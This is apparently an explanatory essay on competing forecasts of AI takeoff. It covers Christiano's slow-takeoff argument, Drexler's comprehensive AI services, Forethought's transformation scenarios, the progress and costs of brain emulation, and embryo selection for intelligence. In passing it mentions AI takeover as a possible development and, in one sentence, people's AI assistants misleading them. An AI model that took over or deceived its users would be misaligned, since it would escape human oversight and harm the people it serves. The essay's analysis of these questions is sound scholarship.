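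Real economies differ from the example in ways that could push the result in either direction. People and AI working together often produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone, as when an AI drafts contracts and a lawyer checks them. Christiano expected this to make AI's effects arrive earlier and the takeoff slower. He gave perhaps a 30 per cent chance that AI's difficulty with long tasks would by itself make the takeoff unambiguously slow. Someone who replied to him thought the gain from combining people and AI would be small enough for forecasters to ignore, but said that changing their mind about this would make a slow takeoff seem likely.

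AI research is a reason to doubt this view. Very few people do it, but a large share of AI systems might. AI progress could therefore speed up once AI does the work of millions of people, long before it does the work of billions and clearly affects world output.

The test can also miss a transformation that has already happened. Economists often measure output by the cost of a fixed basket of goods. Suppose AI makes half of the basket ten times cheaper and the price of the rest doesn't change. Measured output rises by about 82 per cent. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, measured output only doubles, though daily life might be very different in the two cases.

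Christiano thought the biggest question was how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, he thought a slow takeoff was very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the speed of takeoff would depend heavily on how people valued speculative investments in AI. Revenue is a practical measure because anyone can track it for years before world output changes.

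### AI as a collection of services

Christiano's argument leaves open what the weaker AI will be like. Drexler (2019) offered an answer in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He thought people imagined advanced AI as a single mind with goals because minds were the only intelligent systems they had known. By 2019 they could look at actual AI, which came out of research and development and performed tasks such as translating text or recognising images. Drexler called these tasks services, meaning limited jobs done with limited time and resources.

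Drexler reasoned that such services could eventually cover everything. If advances in AI make it possible to automate all human tasks incrementally, then AI can also come to automate the parts of AI research that people still do, including the development of new services. He called the result "comprehensive AI services". In his EA Global talk, he said that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI. A customer who needs something new can get a new service for it, without any single system having to be able to do everything.

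Drexler's example of superintelligence without an agent is a translation system. Knowledge of history, human motives and, for a chemistry textbook, chemistry would help it translate well. It could have more knowledge of all these subjects than any person and still do nothing but translate text. Drexler allowed that people would build agents. He counted a self-driving car as one because it makes plans and acts on them, but he saw it as a product with a limited job.

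Someone at the talk asked whether a system with both general learning and universal competence would be more useful than a system with only one, and whether that favoured agents. Drexler doubted that training one system on everything was a coherent idea, because he could not see what single reward would make it good at organic chemistry, ancient Greek and controlling tennis-playing robots. In the report he also argued that anyone able to build an AI that transforms itself could more easily use the same techniques to build services, including a service that provides new services. He therefore saw very little incentive to build the self-transforming agent.

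Language models have since weakened the first of these answers. Training a system on the single objective of predicting text gives it some competence in chemistry, Greek and many other subjects. Drexler can fairly reply that he was describing what AI does and left open how engineers would build it, and companies do sell access to these models as a service. His point about incentives is also doubtful, because some work does not divide neatly. A person writing a long argument keeps all of it in mind while changing each part, and it is hard to see how a set of narrow services would share that understanding. Customers with such work have a reason to want a single capable agent.

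### Decisive in human hands

Drexler's services matter to the dispute about intermediate technologies mainly because of what people could do with them. He expected that AI could be decisive in skilled human hands before high-level AI arrived. In remarks quoted by Issawiki, he added that a fast takeoff, if it happens, will probably begin in a world "already far up the slope of a slow takeoff trajectory".

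Drexler explained part of his reasoning at EA Global, when someone asked whether the big technology companies could be trusted to align their AI. He asked the audience to picture AI getting steadily better at understanding language, managing battles and planning strategy. Human decision makers could exploit these abilities, and so in principle could a very high-level AI. Drexler worried more about the humans, because he thought they would understand the wider strategic situation sooner and would know how to avoid the attention of intelligence agencies, which is very hard to learn by trial and error.

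He imagined a military commander who asks a planning service for options, each with a different balance between damage to the enemy, civilian deaths and international opinion. The commander chooses among them and wants to keep that power. With good enough plans, such a person might gain a decisive advantage before any AI could seize one for itself. An organisation's goals would then matter more than whether its AI follows instructions.

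This claim doesn't depend on the economic growth Christiano describes. A government could acquire vastly better military planning while world output kept growing by 3 per cent a year, so the faults of the doubling test don't affect the claim. But it is harder to check, because nobody can be sure that an ability is potentially decisive until someone uses it, and a government that has one may prefer to keep it secret.

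Drexler's record as a forecaster is a reason for caution. A reader of Owen Cotton-Barratt's *how and why to read drexler on ai* pointed out that in 1995 Drexler had predicted that by 2026 there would be molecular assemblers, revived frozen patients and uploaded minds, and that a substantial part of the economy would be outside the solar system. Another reader recalled that in 1986 Drexler had correctly predicted a worldwide hypertext system within a decade. Cotton-Barratt replied that he values Drexler's arguments about what technologies are possible but would not rely on him for dates. That defence works better for the services model than for the claim about decisive AI, which predicts the order of events.

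### Which transformation comes first

Cotton-Barratt also listed questions that Drexler says little about, such as which of the many effects of AI to expect first. He took up that question with Lizka Vaintrob and Oliver Sourbut in their December 2025 article for Forethought. Their candidates for the first transformation include:

- economic changes, such as advanced robots in factories and homes, or a glut or shortage of energy
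- scientific changes, such as much faster medical research, or automated AI research that leads to an intelligence explosion
- changes in how people know things, such as strategic forecasts as routine as weather forecasts, or personalised misinformation on a huge scale
- changes in power, such as mass unemployment, more centralised control of armies, or wide access to knowledge about biological weapons
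- changes close to existential, such as AI systems that may deserve moral consideration, or an AI takeover

In this view, an intelligence explosion is one of many important developments, whereas Good's argument was entirely about the explosion. To show why the order of these developments matters, the three authors outline different paths to AGI and ask what a person should do now if they knew which path the world was on.

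If the world is heading for a silent intelligence explosion, with AGI arriving among today's institutions, they think the most important task is preparing to automate safety research. It may also be worth preparing a coordinated slowdown to lengthen the critical period. Most other problems can wait, because superintelligent AI will help with them.

In the "turbocharged economy", the scenario closest to what Christiano expects, AI carries out larger and larger tasks and drives growth in many industries. People learn by trial and error to handle roughly human-level AI agents. Research of every kind speeds up but still needs humans. Many workers lose their jobs while the number of billionaires grows, and the intelligence explosion begins in earnest only later. By then AI will be a much bigger political issue, governments may be struggling to keep up with industry, and quite different groups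 may be in power. The suggested preparations are to build legal and technical frameworks for AI agents and to work to keep power balanced and liberal governments effective.

On the "epistemics first" path, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. It works in the background, more like infrastructure than a tool used for particular jobs. People who use the right systems understand their strategic situation far better than anyone can today, and very large-scale deliberation or agreement may become feasible. Plans for advanced AI can then rely on ambitious coordination. On this view, it makes sense to lay the groundwork for such plans now, give less priority to plans built around how institutions currently make decisions, and study how this path could go wrong, for instance if many people's AI assistants actively misled them.

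The authors believe that AI could reshape how people understand the world and make decisions before anything like agentic superintelligence exists, and that this change could be on the scale of literacy or liberal democracy. They are more confident that the order of these developments matters than that they have predicted it correctly. They give no probabilities for the three paths, which makes their analysis less useful for deciding how to divide a budget.

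One reader of Forethought's newsletter thought the list had left out an important candidate, a shift to AI agents that negotiate, sign contracts and trade on people's behalf. If this goes badly, most economic activity could take place between agents, with humans neither overseeing it nor benefiting from it. If it goes well, people might reach agreements about shared problems that are too difficult to negotiate now. The shift would begin in the economy and then change how people coordinate, so it does not fit neatly into either of the two gradual paths.

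A commenter on Lizka Vaintrob's post about the article raised a different worry. The authors think better tools for understanding and coordination are generally good to have early, but the commenter objected that a government would probably get them before the public did. A government with authoritarian tendencies could use its superior strategic insight to make its hold on power permanent. It would not have to mislead anyone, and the public might never learn that the technology existed.

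Vaintrob shared the concern and agreed that it matters who gets the tools first. Another author thought that spreading access might be enough if the same tools could also counter their own misuse. Checking whether a proposal concentrates power is often easier than devising one that does, which favours defenders as long as they can see the proposal. They lose that advantage if a government keeps both its tools and its plans secret.

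## Whether brain emulation would arrive in one step

Christiano's argument assumes that a slightly worse version of a technology does almost as much as the finished one. A brain emulation, which is a computer model of a human brain, may be an exception. Robin Hanson calls emulation an all-or-nothing technology. A nearly complete emulation can't do anybody's job, while a complete one can do almost any mental work a person can, and it can run on hardware that keeps getting better. Other software takes over work one task at a time. Hanson therefore expects ordinary AI to displace people gradually, and emulations to displace nearly all of them over a short period.

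Engineers usually build a machine that almost does what they want before they build one that does it, and they know roughly why it works. The makers of a brain emulation would be copying a design they had never worked out, so it might arrive in one step. Katja Grace compared this to living next door to an advanced civilisation's nanotechnology, locked in a box. Years of progress in lock-picking would produce nothing until one more improvement gave access to all of it. She could not think of anything else that people try to copy from animals in this way. Another participant answered that there is a continuum between copying a brain in detail and learning useful principles from it, so a growing understanding of brains could have large effects well before anyone could emulate one.

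### What an emulation needs

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. Both produce the same outputs as the original brain, but an emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail.

After a brain is sliced and imaged, as Bostrom described, software traces its neurons and people correct the software's mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Images of a whole human brain, which has 86 billion neurons, would fill at least two billion terabytes.

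A connectome doesn't show how each neuron behaves. Researchers model each neuron as a set of equations with adjustable parameters, such as how quickly the cell recovers after firing, and set those parameters by comparing the model with recordings from living brains. These recordings are the scarcest input to brain emulation. No one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, cell by cell.

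*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo that relies heavily on the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, divides this problem in two. The biophysics of how a neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds is well established, but it is far less clear how the neuron's connections change over hours and days as the brain learns. The methods that can image a single synapse destroy the tissue, so nobody can look at the same synapse twice.

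Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), estimates that a model of a mouse brain with the simplest possible neurons would need about 20 graphics processors (GPUs), and a similar model of a human brain about 20,000. The GPUs would spend most of their time moving data.

How abruptly emulation arrives depends on whether the scans, the models of cells or the computing power come last. If computing power comes last, researchers will already have a working model that runs too slowly or costs too much, and people will be able to track its falling price. If the models of cells come last, the scans and computers will already exist, and one discovery could turn previously useless data into a mind that is cheap to copy from the first day. For small animals, computing power is clearly not the obstacle. According to Schons, a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons,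 yet nobody has a faithful model of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons.

### The age of em

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), which Scott Alexander reviewed on Slate Star Codex, describes what happens once the technologies needed for brain emulation are all in place, which Hanson expected in roughly a century. An em, or emulated brain, has no natural body, can run faster or slower than a person, and is as easy to copy as any other file. If Google has a thousand openings for programmers, it can find one brilliant and very hard-working programmer and fill them all with copies of her. With an unlimited supply of workers, wages fall to the cost of renting the hardware that an em runs on. A hospital could save a copy of a surgeon after a good night's sleep, run that copy until it got tired, then delete it and start again from the saved version.

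Hanson expected an economy of brain emulations, or "ems", to double every month, week or even day, whereas today's economy doubles about every fifteen years. Ordinary humans would be too slow to do anything useful, but those with savings would become extremely rich. He expected something else, perhaps a superintelligent AI, to replace the em economy after a year or two, by which time fast ems would have experienced thousands of years.

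In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), Carl Shulman questioned an earlier version of this scenario. He argued that an emulation project could start an intelligence explosion once it could copy its own engineers and run them faster than people. The competitive economy Hanson describes might then never have time to form.

Shulman's *“Evicting” Brain Emulations* (2008), published a day later, supposed that it did form. Millions of copies of a programmer called Alice live on a Google server farm, all experts in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of Bob, who knows the new one, offer to work for less. The Alices know that Google is about to delete them, so they have strong reason to resist, and all the other ems who expect the same fate are potential allies.

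If ems successfully resist deletion, the owners of capital lose their wealth. If they don't, somebody must be able to control ems so thoroughly that whole lineages accept their own destruction, and Shulman pointed out that a group with such control could also use its ems to take over the world. Either outcome would end the orderly market in Hanson's book. Hanson had argued that early ems would be copies of sane, well-paid people, who would probably not be loyal enough to one another to form strong cartels. That makes a conspiracy among different kinds of em less likely, but millions of copies of the same person, all facing deletion at once, would have very little reason to disagree.

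### What could come before a working em

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a reason for Bostrom's view that brain-inspired AI would come before even a crude emulation. Engineers building brain-inspired AI need to grasp the brain's general principles, and when they don't know how some part of it works, they can substitute an algorithm of their own that does the same job. Emulation requires detailed knowledge of the brain, so its builders can't fill gaps this way. Eth also doubts that anyone will get the necessary detail without nanoscale probes that can observe synapses at work in a living brain, and nobody has built such probes.

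Eth reports that Bostrom considers brain-inspired AI the most dangerous kind. It would be messier than AI designed from scratch, which would make it harder to give chosen values, and it would lack the compassion that an emulated person might have. The same concern may lie behind *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an Effective Altruism Forum post which argues that research towards emulation is probably very harmful, even though a finished emulation would be an AGI with mostly human values. If so, the all-or-nothing step might never happen, because a by-product of the research would transform the world first.

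Neuroscience has begun to produce results that such an AI might use. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe a study of the elephantnose fish that combined a wiring map of part of its hindbrain with other evidence. They call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in any vertebrate's brain. Byrnes thinks a learning algorithm is what separates today's AI from superintelligence.

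The average effect may still be tiny. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to AI progress and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. The memo's author worked out this and many of its other figures with help from the AI model Claude. The estimate is an average over many possible outcomes, so it would not reassure anyone who fears that a single discovery could bring advanced AI forward by much more.

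Other partial results fit Hanson's view better. A good emulation of a mouse might let researchers test psychiatric drugs without a living animal. A prosthesis for a damaged brain region would only have to send the right signals to the tissue around it, so simulating that region would be enough, and patients would want one decades before anyone could run a whole mind. (A prosthesis that improved a healthy brain would be a form of human enhancement.) Neither would replace a human worker, so the economic effects of ems might still arrive all at once, but both would give people warning. Because scanning destroys the brain, a team that forgot to measure something important could not scan it again, so any careful project would emulate at least one mouse before attempting a person.

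Crude human emulations challenge the all-or-nothing claim more directly. According to the memo, an emulation with the right wiring but no ability to learn might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. One with slightly wrong learning rules might drift away from the original person, much as someone changes during a long course of drugs.

Hanson expects many copies to work for about an hour and then stop, since that is roughly how long people can work between breaks. Such copies would hardly need lasting memories. An emulation that stayed coherent for an hour could therefore do much of the work in an economy of emulations, even if it could never sustain a career. Extending coherence from minutes to hours to weeks would give emulation a series of useful stages. There would still be a threshold at the start, because an emulation that loses coherence after three minutes is no use to an employer.

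### Alexander's objection and Hanson's answers

Alexander thought that AI would arrive before brain emulation because engineers usually succeed before they understand the biology. They built cars from the physics of combustion, without first learning how proteins move a muscle. The Wright brothers took ideas from birds, but their aeroplane did not flap its wings. He wrote that even slavish copying of biology is very hard, and he thought Hanson had underestimated the difficulty.

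In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander also accused Hanson of holding AI forecasts to a stricter standard than emulation forecasts. In surveys, AI researchers have generally predicted human-level AI in less than 50 years. Hanson preferred his own conversations with experienced researchers, who told him that their fields had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way in twenty years. At that rate, reaching human level would take 200 to 400 years in total. For emulation, Alexander complained, Hanson cited a few hopeful futurists and asked no neuroscientists.

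Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that his book is about what would happen if cheap ems were the next great change. He called the likelihood of that a side issue, on which he claimed less expertise, and noted that Alexander had accepted nearly everything the book said on its main subject. This describes the book fairly but doesn't answer the objection. When Hanson defended the order of events, he relied on past rates of progress and said he remembered earlier AI demonstrations that had seemed just as impressive for their time. AI has since advanced far faster than he extrapolated.

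Other critics granted that ems might come first but expected AI to follow within hours, making the age of em too short to matter. Hanson replied by supposing that AI requires three centuries of progress at ordinary rates, or twenty doublings of an economy that doubles every fifteen years. If ems arrive halfway through, the remaining ten doublings take ten months if the em economy doubles monthly. Ems fast enough to fit a century-long career into each doubling would live through a thousand years in that time.

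The critics imagined a million brilliant brain emulations making rapid progress in AI research. Hanson thought that most useful innovation comes from outside formal research, and that research results grow only roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many researchers would produce about ten times the results.

The calculation is sound, but it depends on AI being centuries away. If AI would otherwise have arrived thirty years after the first ems, only two doublings would remain, and the age of em would last two months. Eth identified the same hidden assumption. Ems have to arrive long before other AI would have, then become cheaper than human workers and reshape the economy before anyone, including the ems, builds something better.

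### Emulation in 2025 and 2026

Alexander wrote in 2016 that researchers were still struggling to make a digital worm wriggle. They have since succeeded, and progress on the fruit fly has been faster. The table draws on Zanichelli and colleagues, Schons, and Januszewski and Jain to show how far researchers have got with four animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most advanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
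| Roundworm | 300 | About ten individuals | Crawls in realistic zigzags and responds to simple sensations |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete brain and nerve cord in both sexes | Reproduces feeding and grooming responses |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 per cent of the brain | Covers about 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Includes every neuron, but with guessed wiring |

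Researchers published the first wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans's nervous system in 1986. In OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, simulated neurons move a simulated body but get no feedback from it. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, adds this feedback but cannot learn. One group activated neurons in living worms with light and measured the effect on other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes the wiring did not predict, because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside their synapses.

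Schons argues that the worm is harder to study than its size suggests, in response to critics who often treat it as proof that emulation is hopeless. Its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and the best recordings capture about half of its neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it moves freely. These difficulties help explain modellers' limited success with the worm, but they give little reason to expect more success with mice or humans, because most of their neurons lie too deep to observe with a microscope.

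In 2024, a group at Berkeley built a model of the fly's brain from its complete wiring diagram. They sent simulated sugar signals to its taste neurons. The activity that spread from there matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, but most of the simulated brain stayed inactive, and the model could not fly, court or learn.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems said it had connected this kind of model to a virtual body, an announcement The Decoder covered in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes much more modest claims. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain model, and uses a few of its outputs to move the body. When virtual dust collects on the antennae, the fly stops to clean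 them.

The walking, however, comes from separate controllers trained to imitate real flies. The brain model steers them through a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain, and the team set by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The simulated fly's vision has almost no influence on its behaviour. By the definition Zanichelli and colleagues use, this is closer to a simulation than an emulation, because much of the behaviour has different causes from a real fly's.

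Newer maps may help fix this. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026, in which local circuits spread through the body coordinate behaviour. A model of the brain alone therefore leaves out part of the control system. In September 2026, Januszewski, Jain and their collaborators published a map of the male fly's complete brain and nerve cord. It has 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, making it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Their team has also released preliminary data on both the activity and the wiring of the same young zebrafish, which researchers need to learn how to predict one from the other.

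In 2024, a group at Fudan University in China ran a human-scale simulation of 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain time took ten hours. The group estimated the wiring from a scan of one author's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to show cells. The simulation was a good test of the computers, but it provided very little evidence of how close anyone is to emulating a person.

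### What a human emulation would cost

A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping one mouse brain would take up to 17 years, and that checking the software's tracing by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, which makes its connections visible under ordinary microscopes, and can label each neuron with its own combination of proteins. Narrow AI is an intermediate technology on the path to emulation. An AI program from Google has cut the human checking, one of the most expensive steps, by a factor of about 80.

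Schons suggests that a whole human brain could be emulated in the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, provided that researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. He warns that the cost could easily be ten times higher and the date 20 to 50 years later. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* likewise says that such an emulation is probably a few decades away.

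Schons adds that the first human emulation will probably combine data from many people and have no particular person's memories or personality. This is a serious problem for Hanson's scenario, in which employers copy a brilliant programmer because she can already program. Someone would have to teach a generic brain a profession, and it could learn only if its makers had worked out how connections between neurons change. At least one more stage would therefore separate the first emulation from the first one employers would want to hire.

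Advanced AI could considerably shorten the wait for emulation. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, if AGI arrived tomorrow, emulation would still take at least six months on very optimistic assumptions, and more likely over a year. Neurons for experiments need one to three months to mature in the lab, and scanning a human brain within a year would take around 16,000 microscopes. Emulation could then arrive quite suddenly, but it would be one of the products of AGI rather than the cause of the transformative change.

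### What language models leave of the scenario

Language models now do much of the mental work that Hanson expected ems to do. A company that wants a thousand programmers can run a thousand copies of one model and delete them when the job is finished. Some of Hanson's predictions, such as wages falling towards the cost of hardware and workers existing for a single task, depend only on cheap copying, so they may also apply to language models. His chapters on how ems would sleep, fall in love and retire assume that ems have human minds.

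Language models can also imitate particular people. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a model trained on someone's diary. It might reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would remember the event or say that it could not. The diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. A person who wrote 1,000 words a day for fifty years would produce about 110 megabytes of text, while the memo puts the wiring of a human brain at about two petabytes, nearly 20 million times as much.

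An employer may not care that the memory is invented. An imitation is enough for someone who wants reports in a particular expert's style, but presumably not for someone who hopes to live on after death. Language models therefore remove much of the commercial reason to build ems, which Hanson's economy depends on, but not the personal reason.

Hanson considered whether ordinary software might already be doing most mental work when ems arrived. He argued that software's main advantage over people is its fast-improving hardware. Ems would run on the same hardware, so they would win back many of the jobs that people had lost. He also thought that brains are better integrated than artificial software and would keep an edge on many tasks for a long time. He wrote that his book would be a useful guide to the ems' part of the economy even if they earned only a tenth of the world's income, and he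 raised to 80 per cent his estimate of the chance that the book would prove useful. In the book, as Alexander quotes it, he had expected it to inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if its assumptions held, and at least 10 per cent if they might not.

An em would still cost more to run than other software on the same hardware. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an em would occupy around 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $40,000 an hour. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. The em would also think at most about five times as fast as a person, whereas Hanson, according to Eth, expected ems to typically think about 1,000 times as fast. At five times human speed, a two-year age of em would feel like ten years to the ems rather than millennia.

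An hour of an em's work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour from a senior professional who charges $200. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, ems would take 13 to 19 years to match the professional's rate. They would take even longer to become as cheap as the median worker, which is when the period covered by Hanson's forecast begins. So even if emulation suddenly started to work, it might remain too expensive for wide use for decades.

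Compression could make brain emulations (ems) much cheaper. One estimate suggests that matching the brain's thinking without copying its biology would take about a thousandth of the computing needed for a detailed emulation. An em would then cost $40 an hour, but nobody knows whether a compressed em would still be the same person over months or years. AI built for the job would probably still be cheaper, since it would not include the parts of a brain that are irrelevant to work.

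The conditional forecast in *The Age of Em* has largely not been refuted, because nothing since 2016 has tested what a world of cheap brain emulations, or ems, would be like. Disputes about that world also remain unresolved. Alexander expected employers to alter ems until they wanted only to work, whereas Hanson thought that breaks, friendships and wandering minds make people more productive and would survive competition.

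It has become much harder for brain emulations (ems) to be the next great change, because AI would have to stall for decades or governments would have to stop it. According to the memo, a worldwide halt to AI development is the most promising setting in which ems could make the arrival of advanced AI safer. The memo gives about a 1 per cent chance that such a halt is politically possible and that ems would be useful during it.

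## The view that improved human beings will come first

Brain emulation would require building a working mind from scans, whereas human enhancement would start with minds that already work and improve them with better tools, implants or genes. People who expect enhancement to come first claim that more capable people will appear before AGI does, and will then make wiser choices about whether and how to build it. The second claim is harder to establish, because the improved people would have to arrive early enough, and differ enough from everyone else, to change what happens.

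### Engelbart and Vinge

The engineer Douglas Engelbart drew up an early plan of this kind at the Stanford Research Institute. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office, he proposed using computers to make people better at solving complex problems. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he counted people as augmented if they understood a problem sooner or better. He had in mind a whole way of life rather than "isolated clever tricks". In a passage from the 1962 report discussed by Nielsen (2015), he described hunches and trial and error being used alongside powerful concepts, better notation and electronic aids.

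Douglas Engelbart's team built much of what he had in mind. In San Francisco in 1968, he showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, email, video conferencing and the first mouse the public had seen.

Vinge later called this sort of work intelligence amplification and counted it among his routes to the singularity. He thought it easier than pure AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making the human mind, and improving a mind should be simpler than working out what a mind is before building one. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

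Vinge believed that competition made the singularity inevitable, but that people still had "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and could start it in ways that were less harmful than others. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which something small can set off, and admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

### Why Engelbart's team did not take over the world

In 2008 Robin Hanson used Engelbart's career to test whether better tools could give one group a runaway lead. His exchange with Yudkowsky appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). People use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes the tools in a set help improve one another, so the whole set improves very quickly. Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool that finds such a set and keeps the improvements to itself, using them only to make its own developers more productive. It reveals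 itself once its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries.

Hanson thought Engelbart had come closer to this than anyone else he knew of. Engelbart saw before almost everyone that computers could help people build better computer tools, correctly predicted what many of those tools would look like, and led a skilled team for years. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. The team's tools do not seem to have made its members extraordinarily productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

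Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He then asked why, if the UberTool story is implausible, anyone should expect a small team of AIs to improve itself and take over.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools left the most important part of the work untouched. Suppose Engelbart expected easy cutting and pasting to make a writer 20 per cent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is handling the typewriter. The real gain would be 2 per cent, because the writer's brain still has to come up with the sentences. The same applies to inventing better computers. Each improvement therefore leads to much less than one further improvement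 of the same size, and the process dies out, like the reaction in a nuclear pile below the critical point.

The team also depended on progress made by others. Yudkowsky calculated that if a company creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, making its staff 50 per cent more productive speeds up its progress by only half a per cent, because it still buys chips and electricity from outsiders whose work it cannot improve. Such a company might as well sell its tools, which is roughly what happened. Yudkowsky remarked that computer mice did spread around the world, but as part of ordinary economic growth.

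Hanson objected that computers had surely made office workers far more than 10 per cent more productive, and asked why only changes to the mind should count as self-reinforcing. Yudkowsky replied that the important gain was in making better tools, and doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

Their explanations are compatible, and both count against steering. Tools like Engelbart's spread to everyone, including people whose plans the inventor might dislike. Yudkowsky's argument applies less well to a tool that does some of the hard thinking itself, as coding assistants now do, but in that case the machine is improving at least as fast as its user.

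### Choosing among embryos

Yudkowsky allowed one exception, writing that the outcome might have been very different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Genetic selection raises intelligence itself, though slowly, and researchers have worked out its likely effects in more detail than those of any other enhancement method.

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA of each one and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated what this could do for intelligence. The expected gain is

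gain = E(n) × s

where n is the number of embryos, E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, and s is the spread (the standard deviation) of the predicted trait among siblings. For ten embryos, E(n) is 1.54. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, reports that Shulman and Bostrom set s at 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos should therefore score 11.5 points higher, on average, than one picked at random.

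The spread, s, depends on how well the score predicts IQ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population, and about half of the genetic variation occurs between siblings. If a score explains a share r² of the differences in IQ, then s is roughly 15 × √(r²/2). A spread of 7.5 points requires a score that explains half of the differences in IQ, and no existing score comes near that.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay by a critic of the industry, puts the accuracy of current polygenic scores for IQ at 4.9 per cent. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who moved from AI alignment to work on human intelligence, cites a score that explains more than 12 per cent of the variance. The table applies the formula to all three cases.

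| Embryos | E(n) | Gain if the score explains 50% | Gain at 12% | Gain at 4.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2.1 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 5.7 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 9.2 points | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 points | 11.9 points | 7.6 points |

Going from 10 embryos to 100 adds less than going from one to 10, because each new embryo is less likely to beat the best so far.

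Even these figures overstate the likely gain, because they leave out the chance that the chosen embryo never becomes a baby. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern calculated that selecting from ten embryos with the best predictor of 2016 would add about 3 points. He then used data from two groups of patients to model real clinics, where patients typically have about five embryos and some of those do not survive storage, fail to implant or miscarry. The gains fell to 0.39 and 0.68 points.

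Scores may also predict less well among embryos than their published accuracy suggests. Researchers usually develop them by comparing unrelated people, who differ in upbringing as well as genes. Embryos from the same couple would grow up in the same home. Patrick Turley, an economist quoted in USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized*, warned that weak predictors would do even worse in an IVF clinic than in the setting they were designed for.

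Companies sell the service anyway. Gwern dates the first baby selected on several traits at once to 2020, and by 2025 the American companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were openly offering scores that covered intelligence. A reader of the online magazine Aporia reported that Herasight's own calculator shows a gain of about 7 points from ten embryos if the best one implants. By the formula above, a gain that large requires a score that explains about 18 per cent of the differences in IQ, nearly four times the critic's figure. Part of the gap may come from how each side corrects for errors in IQ tests.

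*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that selecting among ten embryos could add about 6 IQ points, at the highest accuracy it considers possible within families. It notes that a person's score typically changes by 8 points when they retake a test a month later. Parents would therefore have little chance of noticing the gain in their own child. The gain could still matter across a population, because a small shift in the average has a larger effect at the extremes. A gain of 3.6 points roughly doubles the share of children who score above 145, and a gain of 11.5 points multiplies it about fivefold.

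But embryo selection would benefit only children conceived through IVF, and Gwern doubts that more than about 10 per cent of Americans would ever use IVF for this purpose. Shulman and Bostrom themselves thought that embryo selection alone might have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next fifty years.

### Selecting over generations of cells

They expected far more from repeating the process before anyone is born. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would pick the best embryos, take stem cells from them and turn those cells into sperm and eggs within about six months. It would then cross the sperm and eggs to make new embryos and start again. Only the last generation of embryos would become children.

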